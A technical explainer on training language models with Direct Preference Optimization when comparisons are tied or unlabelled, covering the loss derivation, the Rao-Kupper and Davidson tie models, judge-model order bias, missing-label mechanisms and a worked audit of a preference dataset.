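# Direct Preference Optimization when comparisons are tied or labels are missing

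## What DPO assumes about a comparison, and how ties can be modelled

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. A person or another model marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training then shifts the language model's probabilities towards the preferred response and away from the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single classification-style loss. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did about as well as RLHF or better. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts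 beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the RLHF baseline. Many variants have followed, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats a triple of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response as the basic unit of data.

A lot of feedback does not come in triples. Suppose a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine, and a developer has three pairs of answers on file. In the first pair, one answer lays out a four-week plan and the other only remarks that running is popular. A judge prefers the plan, so this is a clear pair. In the second, the answers are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The judge calls them equally good, so this is a tied pair. The third holds two more training plans, one with intervals and one with long slow runs. Nobody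 has compared them, so this is an unlabelled pair.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) takes the two questions from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The first is labelled "chosen" there, since conventional preference datasets have no place for a tie. Ten reward models trained on that dataset gave the two questions almost the same score, with an average gap of 0.0027 and a standard deviation of 0.22 across models. Most readers would probably call the pair a tie too. The scores suggest a tie but do not prove it, because ten models with the same training data could also agree on a gap of zero if none of them had learned what separates the two questions.

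DPO's loss requires a winner and a loser, so only a pair with a clear preference fits it. The derivation shows whether this requirement is just a matter of data format or something deeper.

### From a reward to a loss

Write x for the prompt, y for a response, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) produces y in answer to x. For a whole response this is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. Suppose for the moment that some reward r(x, y) scores every possible response. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

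E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses that π itself generates. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It equals the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The number β, which is positive, sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, or drift into text for which the reward is no longer accurate.

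This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when π = π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy. A smaller β makes this policy favour higher-reward responses more strongly. For example, if the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy produces the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as often at β = 0.1.

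For a language model the formula is of little direct use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference policy's probability of the response. Anyone with both models can compute it. The second term remains intractable, but it depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of a second response to the same prompt and it disappears:

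d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · log( π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

This difference d is the reward margin. The β · log Z(x) term cancels only between two responses to the same prompt. It stays in the expression for an unpaired response, which has no other response to compare it to, so any method for such data has to handle it another way.

So far the argument has involved optimisation only, with no claim about how judges behave. That claim comes in with the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons, under which the first response wins with probability

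P(y₁ wins) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = σ(d), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The last step is ordinary maximum likelihood. DPO replaces π_r with the policy in training, lists the winner of each clear pair first, and chooses the policy that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. The loss for one pair is −log σ(d), and DPO minimises its average over the dataset.

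### One clear pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, and training has raised the log-probability of the four-week running plan from −42 to −36 and lowered that of the useless remark from −40 to −44. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, so the margin is d = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the plan wins with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313.

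How hard does this pair still pull on the model? The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−d) · [ ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ].

A gradient descent step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the weight σ(−d) scales the step. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a margin d of zero and a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.269 for a pair with d = 1 and 0.731 for a pair the model has the wrong way round, with d = −1. Pairs in the wrong order therefore affect training much more than pairs with a comfortable margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

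At β = 0.5, the same changes in log-probability would give d = 5 and a weight of 0.007, so the pair would have almost no further effect on training. With a higher β, a smaller departure from the reference policy is enough to account for the verdict. The loss depends only on the difference, so it falls when the plan becomes more likely, but also when both answers become less likely, provided the remark's log-probability drops more.

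### Where the tied and the unlabelled pair fail

The two Bradley-Terry probabilities, σ(d) and σ(−d), always add up to one, so the model gives probability zero to any other verdict, such as "neither". Even when two responses are exactly equal in quality (d = 0), it predicts that the judge will pick one of them, each with probability 1/2.

A developer can of course put one of the two clarifying questions into the winner's slot anyway. The trouble is what the loss then rewards. Because −log σ(d) keeps falling as d grows, however large d already is, training on that pair pushes the two questions apart. It does so even from d = 0, the margin that a tie would suggest, where the weight is still 0.5. No finite margin minimises the loss on a single pair. (Across many similar pairs with winners picked at random, the pushes may cancel, which is a different matter.)

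The unlabelled pair fails for another reason. Maximum likelihood needs an observed verdict, and this pair has none, so it contributes no term to the likelihood. Treating it as a tie would be a mistake, because a tie is evidence that d is small, whereas a missing label by itself carries no information about d. If asked, the judge might have found the interval plan far better than the long slow runs.

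Changing the formula cannot supply a missing verdict, but it does help with ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the expression for the reward margin comes from the KL-penalised objective and does not depend on Bradley-Terry. Any rule that turns d into probabilities of verdicts can therefore replace Bradley-Terry, including a rule with three verdicts.

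### The Rao-Kupper model: a threshold of perception

*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, describes how analysts handled ties at the time. Some methods forbade them, while others ignored them or divided them equally or at random between the two items. The thesis argues that forbidding ties in effect assumes that a judge can perceive every difference, however small. It instead proposes a threshold t, where the judge declares a tie if the difference between their responses to the two items lies between −t and t.

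Rao and Kupper built the same idea into the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains their formulas in terms of a judge who estimates the difference between two items with some error, and declares a tie when the estimate is smaller than a threshold α in absolute value. The estimate is d plus a random error from the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ. The first response wins if the estimate exceeds α, which happens with probability σ(d − α). The second wins if the estimate falls below −α, which happens with probability σ(−d − α). The remaining probability is the probability of a tie.

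The older literature writes this in terms of strengths, λ = exp(r), and a tie parameter ν = exp(α):

P(y₁ wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + νλ₂)

P(y₂ wins) = λ₂ / (λ₂ + νλ₁)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) λ₁λ₂ / [ (λ₁ + νλ₂)(λ₂ + νλ₁) ].

At ν = 1 the threshold is zero, ties have zero probability, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The first display of the win probability in the preprint by Chen and colleagues has a misprint, with λ₁ appearing twice in the denominator. The preprint's appendix and Hunter both give the form above. Liu, Ge and Zhu use the same model for language-model rewards, writing θ for ν.

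In DPO, the threshold applies to d, which contains β, so the same ν corresponds to a different gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios when β changes. With ν = 3, the threshold is ln 3, or about 1.1. That is a gap of 11 at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 0.5.

### The Davidson model: the odds stay the same

Davidson started in 1970 from a principle about choice, without any picture of a judge's perception. Luce's choice axiom, in the form that matters here, requires the odds between two options to depend only on their strengths: the first response should beat the second λ₁/λ₂ times as often as it loses to it. Bradley-Terry has this property, and Davidson wanted to keep it when judges may also answer "tie". He added one requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). The three outcomes then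 have probabilities in the proportions

y₁ wins : y₂ wins : tie = λ₁ : λ₂ : 2ν√(λ₁λ₂),

and dividing each by the sum of all three gives the probabilities themselves. In terms of the margin,

P(y₁ wins) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2νe^(−d/2)).

Setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Hunter reports that Davidson used the geometric mean because the merits of the items can be placed on a linear scale as the logarithms of their strengths. On that scale, the geometric mean is the midpoint between the two items.

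Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe the consequences of this choice. Among comparisons that are not tied, the first response wins with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), as in Bradley-Terry. When the model has a separate strength for each item, the data inform those strengths only through each item's number of wins plus half its number of ties. If every pair of items is compared equally often, the fitted ranking matches a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of the tie parameter. The league-table result does not carry over directly to DPO, because a language model does not have a free strength for each response. It does show that counting a tie as half a win for each side is closely related to a proper statistical model.

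### The two models side by side

The table gives the probabilities at three margins, using Chen and colleagues' values of ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. The row for d = 1 has the same margin as the running-plan example.

| Margin | Model | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | Bradley-Terry | 0.500 | none | 0.500 |
| d = 0 | Rao-Kupper | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
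| d = 0 | Davidson | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| d = 1 | Bradley-Terry | 0.731 | none | 0.269 |
| d = 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| d = 1 | Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
| d = 4 | Bradley-Terry | 0.982 | none | 0.018 |
| d = 4 | Rao-Kupper | 0.948 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| d = 4 | Davidson | 0.776 | 0.210 | 0.014 |

The two tie models are set to give the same tie probability at equal quality, but they diverge as the margin d grows, and by d = 4 Davidson's tie probability is more than four times Rao-Kupper's. Under Rao-Kupper, the tie probability is (ν² − 1) times the product of the two win probabilities, so for large margins it shrinks like e⁻ᵈ. Under Davidson, it is 2ν times the square root of that product, so it shrinks only like e^(−d/2). With these settings, a tie stops being the most likely outcome at d = 0.85 under Rao-Kupper and at d = 1.39 under Davidson. A developer who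 believes that judges almost never call a tie on a pair with a large quality gap has a reason to prefer Rao-Kupper.

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models also disagree about decisive verdicts. At d = 1, the better response wins 73.1% of these under Davidson, the same as under Bradley-Terry, and 81.3% under Rao-Kupper. The Rao-Kupper figure is higher because its threshold turns close calls into ties, which removes the comparisons where a judge most often gets the order wrong. An experiment could in principle test this by letting some judges declare ties and making others choose on the same pairs. If the first group's decisive verdicts are more lopsided, Luce's axiom fails for these judges and the threshold is the better description. The rationales alone can't determine which model is right, and in 2024 Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset in which annotators had marked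 ties.

With tie parameter ν, two equally good responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) under Davidson. Chen and colleagues assumed that this probability is one half, rather than estimating it from judges, which gives ν = 3 and ν = 1 respectively. If judges call only 20% of equally good pairs tied, the matching values are 1.5 and 0.25. Setting ν from the share of ties in a whole dataset would usually make it too small, because most datasets also contain unequal pairs, which tie less often under either model. In Davidson's model, the parameter that Firth and colleagues call δ and Hunter calls θ equals 2ν. Setting δ = 1 when ν = 1 is intended therefore gives equally good responses a tie probability of one third instead of one half.

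## Finding out why a pair has no winner or no label

Both tie models treat a recorded tie as evidence that the reward margin d is small, which is valid only if somebody compared the two responses and couldn't tell which was better. A "tie" in a data file can also mean that two scores rounded to the same number, or that a judge model picked whichever answer came first and a script averaged its conflicting verdicts into a tie. A missing label may mean that there was no money to ask a rater, or that a rater looked at the pair and gave up. So a developer needs to know how each tie and missing label arose before choosing a loss. Database queries settle many cases, and most of the others need repeat judgments.

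### Where ties come from

A reader would probably have no preference between the two clarifying questions about running, even after studying them for an hour. A judge may also call a tie between two training plans when one is slightly better, because the difference is too small for the judge to notice.

A single verdict cannot separate these two cases, and even many verdicts may not. Suppose one response wins a share p of the decisive verdicts, and let δ = p − 1/2. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for the number of decisive verdicts that a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires, at the usual 5% significance level:

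n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ².

If 56% of judges prefer one response, δ is 0.06 and n is about 731. Lee applies the formula to whole models, where collecting that many verdicts is conceivable, but it is impractical for one pair of running plans. A loss for ties can treat a true tie and a slight preference alike, since d is small in both. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to claim that two models are equal, because failing to find a difference with 50 verdicts is weak evidence that there is none.

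Many ties arise because a judge model scores each response separately and a script then compares the scores, which often coincide on a coarse scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge with 20 possible scores that gave the same score to both responses in 67% of pairs. On a matched set of pairs, separate scoring produced ties 59.8% of the time, while direct comparison did so only 3.9% of the time. The set included 3,662 pairs that the judge scored equally but for which the experiment's reference scorer rated one response higher. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Most of these ties therefore came from the scale, and comparing the responses directly can recover a preference, though roughly a fifth of the recovered labels will be wrong.

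Judge models that do compare responses may change their preference when the two responses trade places, which *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a position flip. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model compare summaries in both orders. The largest chose the same position both times, and so a different summary each time, on 18% of examples. The middle size did so on 21% and the smallest on 56%. All three judged the same task, so flips depend on the judge as well as the pair, and the smallest model's flips can't all mark pairs of equal quality.

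Newer judges also give verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that this happened on 25.3% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% in another. The datasets and exact definitions differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges, but they are a reason for developers to measure the rate for their own judge on their own data.

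Some apparent position flips may be random variation between runs rather than an effect of order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judge models on identical inputs at temperature 0, the setting that should make output most repeatable. Verdicts still varied between runs on about 21% of items for one judge and 7.5% for the other. A careful check therefore runs each order several times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) summarizes repeated runs with the flip rate, which is one minus the share of the most common verdict. For example, if ten runs give six verdicts for the first answer, three for the second and one tie, the flip rate is 0.4. It may eventually be possible to detect position flips without running both orders. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, a linear classifier on the judge's internal activations predicted them from a single order for all four judges tested, but this method requires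 access to those activations.

The usual remedy for order bias can hide it later. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's preference probabilities over the two orders. If the judge gives whichever response comes first 90% each time, both responses average 50%, just as they would if the judge had no preference. Storing the verdicts from both orders takes almost no space and makes it possible to distinguish the two cases.

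Two equally bad answers are also a tie, and some interfaces record this case separately. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. According to *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), the winner field in the site's released conversations has four values: model A, model B, "tie" and "tie (bothbad)". Neither the Rao-Kupper nor the Davidson model can use the information that both answers were bad, since d is near zero whether both are excellent or both are useless.

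Finally, a form without a tie option turns ties into winners. In their final evaluations, Lee and colleagues told people to rank summaries and helpful replies without ties. For harmlessness they switched to rating each response separately, because so many responses were equally safe that ranking them was difficult. The same thing happens when a script converts scores into winners. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from the binarized version of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with scores from GPT-4. Two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois both have a score of 8.5 and contain nearly the same facts, yet the dataset lists one as preferred and the other as dispreferred. (An even split among raters can also come from two groups with strong and opposite preferences, which is disagreement rather than indifference.)

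### How often ties occur

Published tie rates depend heavily on who or what did the judging.

| Population | What counts as a tie | Share tied |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each (Lee) | users' tie votes | median 11.4% |
| The closely matched model pairs among those 34 (Lee) | users' tie votes | median 21.1% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations, all votes (Guo and colleagues) | users' tie votes | 29.4% |
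| UltraFeedback, 383,000 pairs (Guo and colleagues) | equal GPT-4 scores | 17.0% |
| UltraFeedback, binarized (Guo and colleagues) | equal GPT-4 scores | 12.1% |
| Judge model with 20 possible scores (*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good*) | equal scores | 67% |

The Chatbot Arena figures seem inconsistent, possibly because some analysts count only "tie" in the winner field while others also count "tie (bothbad)", which gives a higher share. The populations also differ, since 34 heavily compared model pairs are not a sample of all votes. A developer who borrows a tie rate should find out which buttons it covers.

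Lee also reports a correlation of −0.575 between a model pair's tie rate and the size of its preference margin |δ|. Both tie models predict this pattern of more ties where the difference is small. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers 34 model pairs, and the 21.1% figure comes from only the six with a margin of at most 0.10. It also doesn't show directly when individual responses tie. Two models can be evenly matched overall even if one of their two answers is much better on almost every prompt, which may be why even these six pairs mostly received decisive votes.

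The Chatbot Arena votes contain thousands of ties, which seems to qualify Chen and colleagues' remark that they knew of no substantial dataset with annotator-marked ties. But those votes come from a 2023 release and concern models that are long out of date. Comparable human figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce, partly because analysts and curators discard the ties. BigCodeArena, a 2025 platform on which people judge programs after running them, offered both "Tie" and "Both Bad". Lee's analysis drops these votes and reports only how evenly matched the models were, with 27 of 66 model pairs within ten percentage points of an even split. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) accompanies a release of 6,858 human comparisons of websites, but every tie was already removed, so the original tie rate can't be recovered from the file.

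### Why labels are missing

The simplest reason for a missing label is that the developer had the budget to label only n of the pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as a design problem, in which the developer chooses a distribution to draw the n pairs from so that their labels improve the final model as much as possible.

Labels can also be missing after someone has tried to collect them. A rater may skip a pair because it is distressing, needs expertise they lack, or is too close to call. Calls to a judge model can fail and leave no valid score. Curators also delete existing labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe filtering or downweighting items with high disagreement as part of current practice. When Lee and colleagues tested AI labelling of summaries, they kept only examples on which the human annotator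 had reported high confidence. Many product logs record only the response the user saw, so there is no second response to compare it with.

A developer's options for handling a missing verdict depend on how its absence relates to what the verdict would have been. R is 1 if the file contains a verdict for a pair and 0 if it doesn't. X is everything on record about the pair (its prompt, responses, source and so on), and V is the verdict the judge gave or would have given. Statisticians distinguish three situations.

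Labels are missing completely at random when neither a pair's recorded features X nor its verdict V affects the chance of a label, so that P(R = 1 | X, V) = P(R = 1). For example, a developer might draw one pair in ten by lottery and send those pairs to raters. The labelled pairs are then a fair sample of the whole file.

Labels are missing at random when P(R = 1 | X, V) = P(R = 1 | X). The chance of a label may depend on the recorded features X, but among pairs with the same features it doesn't depend on the verdict V. This condition is weaker than the name suggests. Suppose the developer labels every coding pair and a random tenth of the chat pairs. Coding is then overrepresented in the labelled data, but the labelled chat pairs are still a fair sample of all chat pairs, so giving each of them ten times the weight of a coding pair restores the balance.

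Labels are missing not at random when the chance of a label depends on V even after taking X into account. This happens when raters skip close calls. If 300 of 1,000 pairs would be ties and raters skip half of those and nothing else, the file holds 850 verdicts, of which 150 are ties. The tie rate is then 17.6% instead of 30%, and an estimate of the tie parameter ν from that file will be too low even if it allows for unequal pairs.

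*Interaction-as-a-Judge* applied both kinds of filter to its website comparisons. It required the two outputs to differ by at least 5% of their characters, which depends only on the outputs. It also removed ties, which depends directly on the verdict.

Poor record-keeping can turn the second situation into the third. If a developer chooses pairs by a reward model's score and saves the score, the labels are missing at random. Without the saved score, the file has no data to correct for the selection, which still depends on something that predicts the verdict. Missing records of this kind seem to be common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that available datasets typically include the prompt, the responses and the label, and often timestamps. Rater identities are included less reliably, and detailed logs of who received which task are often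 missing.

No calculation on the file alone can rule out the third situation, because it would need the missing verdicts. The direct test is to draw a random sample of the unlabelled pairs and get verdicts for them. Any later correction for selective labelling also needs an estimate of each pair's chance of being labelled, which is easiest to get while the routing logs still exist.

### Clear labels with little preference behind them

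A recorded winner can also be misleading if the same person would not choose it again. Few datasets ask anyone twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow an approximate check, PRISM and PluriHarms. In both, people rate responses or prompts on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers looked for near-identical items rated by the same annotator and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 item pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

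The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from seven prompt pairs, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some difference in ratings was correct. The other three pairs, which had equivalent wording, are better evidence. In those, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. One annotator rated a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, and rated a rewording of it 0.

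PRISM also contained 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same prompt and response more than once and gave inconsistent scores, with an average gap of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", answers from someone with no real opinion. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The team attributed another 14 cases to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to errors in the task, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57% of the inconsistent cases, but this doesn't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on judgment.

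For 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The final labels therefore depend on who remains in the pool, but this result does not show which majority was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested comparisons instead of ratings. Fifty online participants each chose between two AI responses on 20 trials and then explained some of their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants did not object on 91% of the 200 swapped trials (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Many wrote reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

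The result is easy to overread because the page displayed one unfamiliar text with nothing beside it, so noticing the swap was partly a test of memory. Nine participants who raised no objection during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. People can also forget a choice that they made for good reasons. The same experiment provides better evidence about the labels. Participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset only 56.1% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. Wu cites 63% for the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. Both numbers are roughly what one would expect if many pairs were close to ties and the form required a winner.

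Wu also found that labeling mistakes have a larger effect on close pairs than on easy ones. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins changed which response a small reward model preferred on 40% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed it on 23%. This is a harsher test than hidden ties would be, since someone forced to choose between equal responses picks a winner at random, while reversing labels makes them systematically wrong.

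Asking a judge model "are you sure?" is a poor substitute for repeating the measurement. When Wu calmly and falsely told fifteen judges that they had chosen the other response, nine almost always corrected the claim. But much of this depended on the judge's written reasoning still being in the conversation. When only the label remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Rerunning the comparison with no trace of the earlier verdict avoids this problem.

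### A worked audit of 1,000 records

Suppose the developer with the running-plan data has 1,000 records from several sources. The counts below are invented, but each check uses a field or repeat measurement that a real developer could have.

| Records | What the file holds | What reveals the cause | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | one response | second-response field is empty | log kept only the response that the user saw |
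| 150 | two responses, no verdict | no entry in the assignment log | no budget |
| 45 | two responses, no verdict | assignment log has an opening time but no submission | rater skipped or refused |
| 35 | two responses, no final label | separate votes survive in the raw vote table | curator discarded a low-agreement item |
| 10 | two responses, no verdict | raw judge output contains no readable answer | judge model failed |
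| 25 | tie | winner field reads "tie (bothbad)" | two bad answers |
| 45 | tie | score fields are equal; direct comparison in both orders | coarse scale, or a close pair |
| 60 | tie | three fresh raters, with a tie option | indifference, or a difference too small to see |
| 40 | winner from a judge model | verdict reverses in repeated runs with the order swapped | order bias, possibly on a close pair |
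| 130 | winner from a judge model | verdict holds in both orders | stable preference of the judge |
| 300 | winner from a person | form version had no tie option; blind repeat of a random 100 | clear preference or hidden tie |

When the judge model compares the 45 equally scored pairs directly, it picks the same winner in both orders of the responses for 33 pairs and a different winner in each order for 12. The 33 become clear pairs, and the 12 join the 40 pairs whose winner depended on the order.

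On the 60 human ties, at least two of the three fresh raters pick the same response in 16 cases. It is tempting to relabel all 16, but chance alone would produce about that many. If equally good responses tie half the time, each rater picks a given response with probability 1/4, and the probability that at least two of three agree on the same one is

2 × [ 3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ ] = 0.31.

Even if the two responses in each of the 60 pairs were equally good, about 19 pairs would get a majority winner by chance. Unanimity is a better threshold, since chance would produce it on only about two pairs. The developer relabels the six pairs that have a unanimous winner, accepting that a couple may be due to chance, and leaves the other 54 as ties.

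The 300 human winners are too many to recheck, so a random 100 go to new raters who have a tie option. They choose the same winner for 66, the opposite one for 14 and a tie for 20. With a tie option, raters would therefore have marked roughly 60 of the 300 as ties, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 87, but the developer still doesn't know which ones outside the sample. The total number of recorded winners only changes from 470 to 469, but 40 of the original winners have been removed and 39 former ties now have winners.

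The developer can restore the labels of the 35 discarded items for free because their votes still exist. For the 150 pairs that nobody paid to label, the developer reads the script that chose which pairs to send. If the script chose at random, the labels are missing completely at random. If it used a rule based on saved features, they are missing at random. The 45 skipped pairs need new verdicts, so the developer sends a random 20 of them to other raters, and 12 come back as ties. That is 60%, compared with 20% in the repeat sample of human winners. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of prompts that people skip, but the most likely explanation is that raters were avoiding close calls. In that case the labels are missing not at random, and the 25 skipped pairs that still have no verdict probably contain a higher share of ties than the rest of the file.

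## Dropping ties, picking a winner, or splitting the vote

After the audit, the developer still has 54 human ties that look genuine. The simplest ways to handle them keep DPO's loss, −log σ(d), and change only the data. The developer can drop the ties, pick a winner for each one by coin flip, or give each response half a vote. These treatments lead DPO to different reward margins.

Dropping the 54 ties also leaves arbitrary labels in the file. Based on the audit, about 60 of the 300 pairs where a person picked a winner are probably ties too.

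### The margin that minimises the loss

Suppose the data contain many pairs of the same kind, and list the better response as the winner in a share q of them. If the model gives all these pairs the margin m, the average DPO loss is

−q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m).

The derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − q, so the loss falls while σ(m) is below q and rises once σ(m) is above it. The minimum is at σ(m) = q, or

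m* = log( q / (1 − q) ).

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives this result for both clean and noisy labels. Noise changes the learned margin by changing q. Chen and colleagues print the formula with an extra β in front of the logarithm, which doesn't follow from the equation before it. This error doesn't affect ties, because both versions give zero at q = 1/2.

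Choosing how to treat ties therefore means choosing q. If the true margin is d = 1 and judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, the better response wins with probability 0.475, ties with probability 0.415 and loses with probability 0.109.

If the developer drops the ties, q is the better response's share of the decisive verdicts:

q = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.109) = 0.813, so m* = log(0.813 / 0.187) = 1.47.

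If the developer splits the vote, half of the ties count towards each response. Coin flips do the same on average:

q = 0.475 + 0.415/2 = 0.683, so m* = log(0.683 / 0.317) = 0.77.

Suppose instead that the judges follow the Davidson model with ν = 1. The probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are then 0.387, 0.470 and 0.143. Dropping the ties gives q = 0.387 / 0.530 = 0.731 and a margin of exactly 1. Splitting each tie into half-votes gives q = 0.387 + 0.235 = 0.622 and a margin of 0.5.

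| True margin | Treatment of ties | Learned margin, Rao-Kupper (ν = 3) | Learned margin, Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drop | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | coin flip or half-vote | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 4 | drop | 5.05 | 4.00 |
| 4 | coin flip or half-vote | 3.51 | 2.00 |

Whether dropping ties is harmless depends on how they arise. Under the Rao-Kupper model, close calls become ties, so dropping them leaves decisive verdicts that are too lopsided. Davidson ties can be dropped safely because they don't change the odds between the two responses. The same is true if a rater marks 40% of pairs as ties without reading them. When the correct margin is 1, dropping those ties recovers it, while counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 0.57.

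Half-votes always pull q towards one half, whatever produces the ties. If T is the share of ties, then

q(half-vote) − 1/2 = (1 − T) · ( q(ties dropped) − 1/2 ).

In evaluation, the estimated preference margins between models also shrank when Lee counted the ties in Chatbot Arena votes instead of dropping them. Detecting a difference then required more votes.

With β = 0.1, a true margin of 1 corresponds to a gap of 10 between the two responses' log-probability ratios. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties raises this gap to 14.7, and half-votes lower it to 7.7. In the Davidson model with ν = 1, half-votes cut every margin exactly in half. This has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, so a developer can cancel it by tuning β. No single β cancels the Rao-Kupper distortion, because half-votes take about a quarter off small margins but at most 0.51 off large ones.

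The distortion is also smaller when judges seldom call ties. If only 20% of equally good pairs tie, then under Rao-Kupper, dropping ties turns a true margin of 1 into 1.19, and half-votes turn it into 0.96. Under Davidson, dropping ties still leaves the margin at 1, and half-votes reduce it to 0.80.

If ties cluster on certain kinds of prompt, dropping them leaves fewer of those prompts in training. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that a query's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws between chatbots better than the closeness of their ratings did. The same paper does support ignoring draws when rating whole models. Across four rating systems and three datasets, ignoring them improved predictions of later verdicts, including draws, by a relative 1 to 3%.

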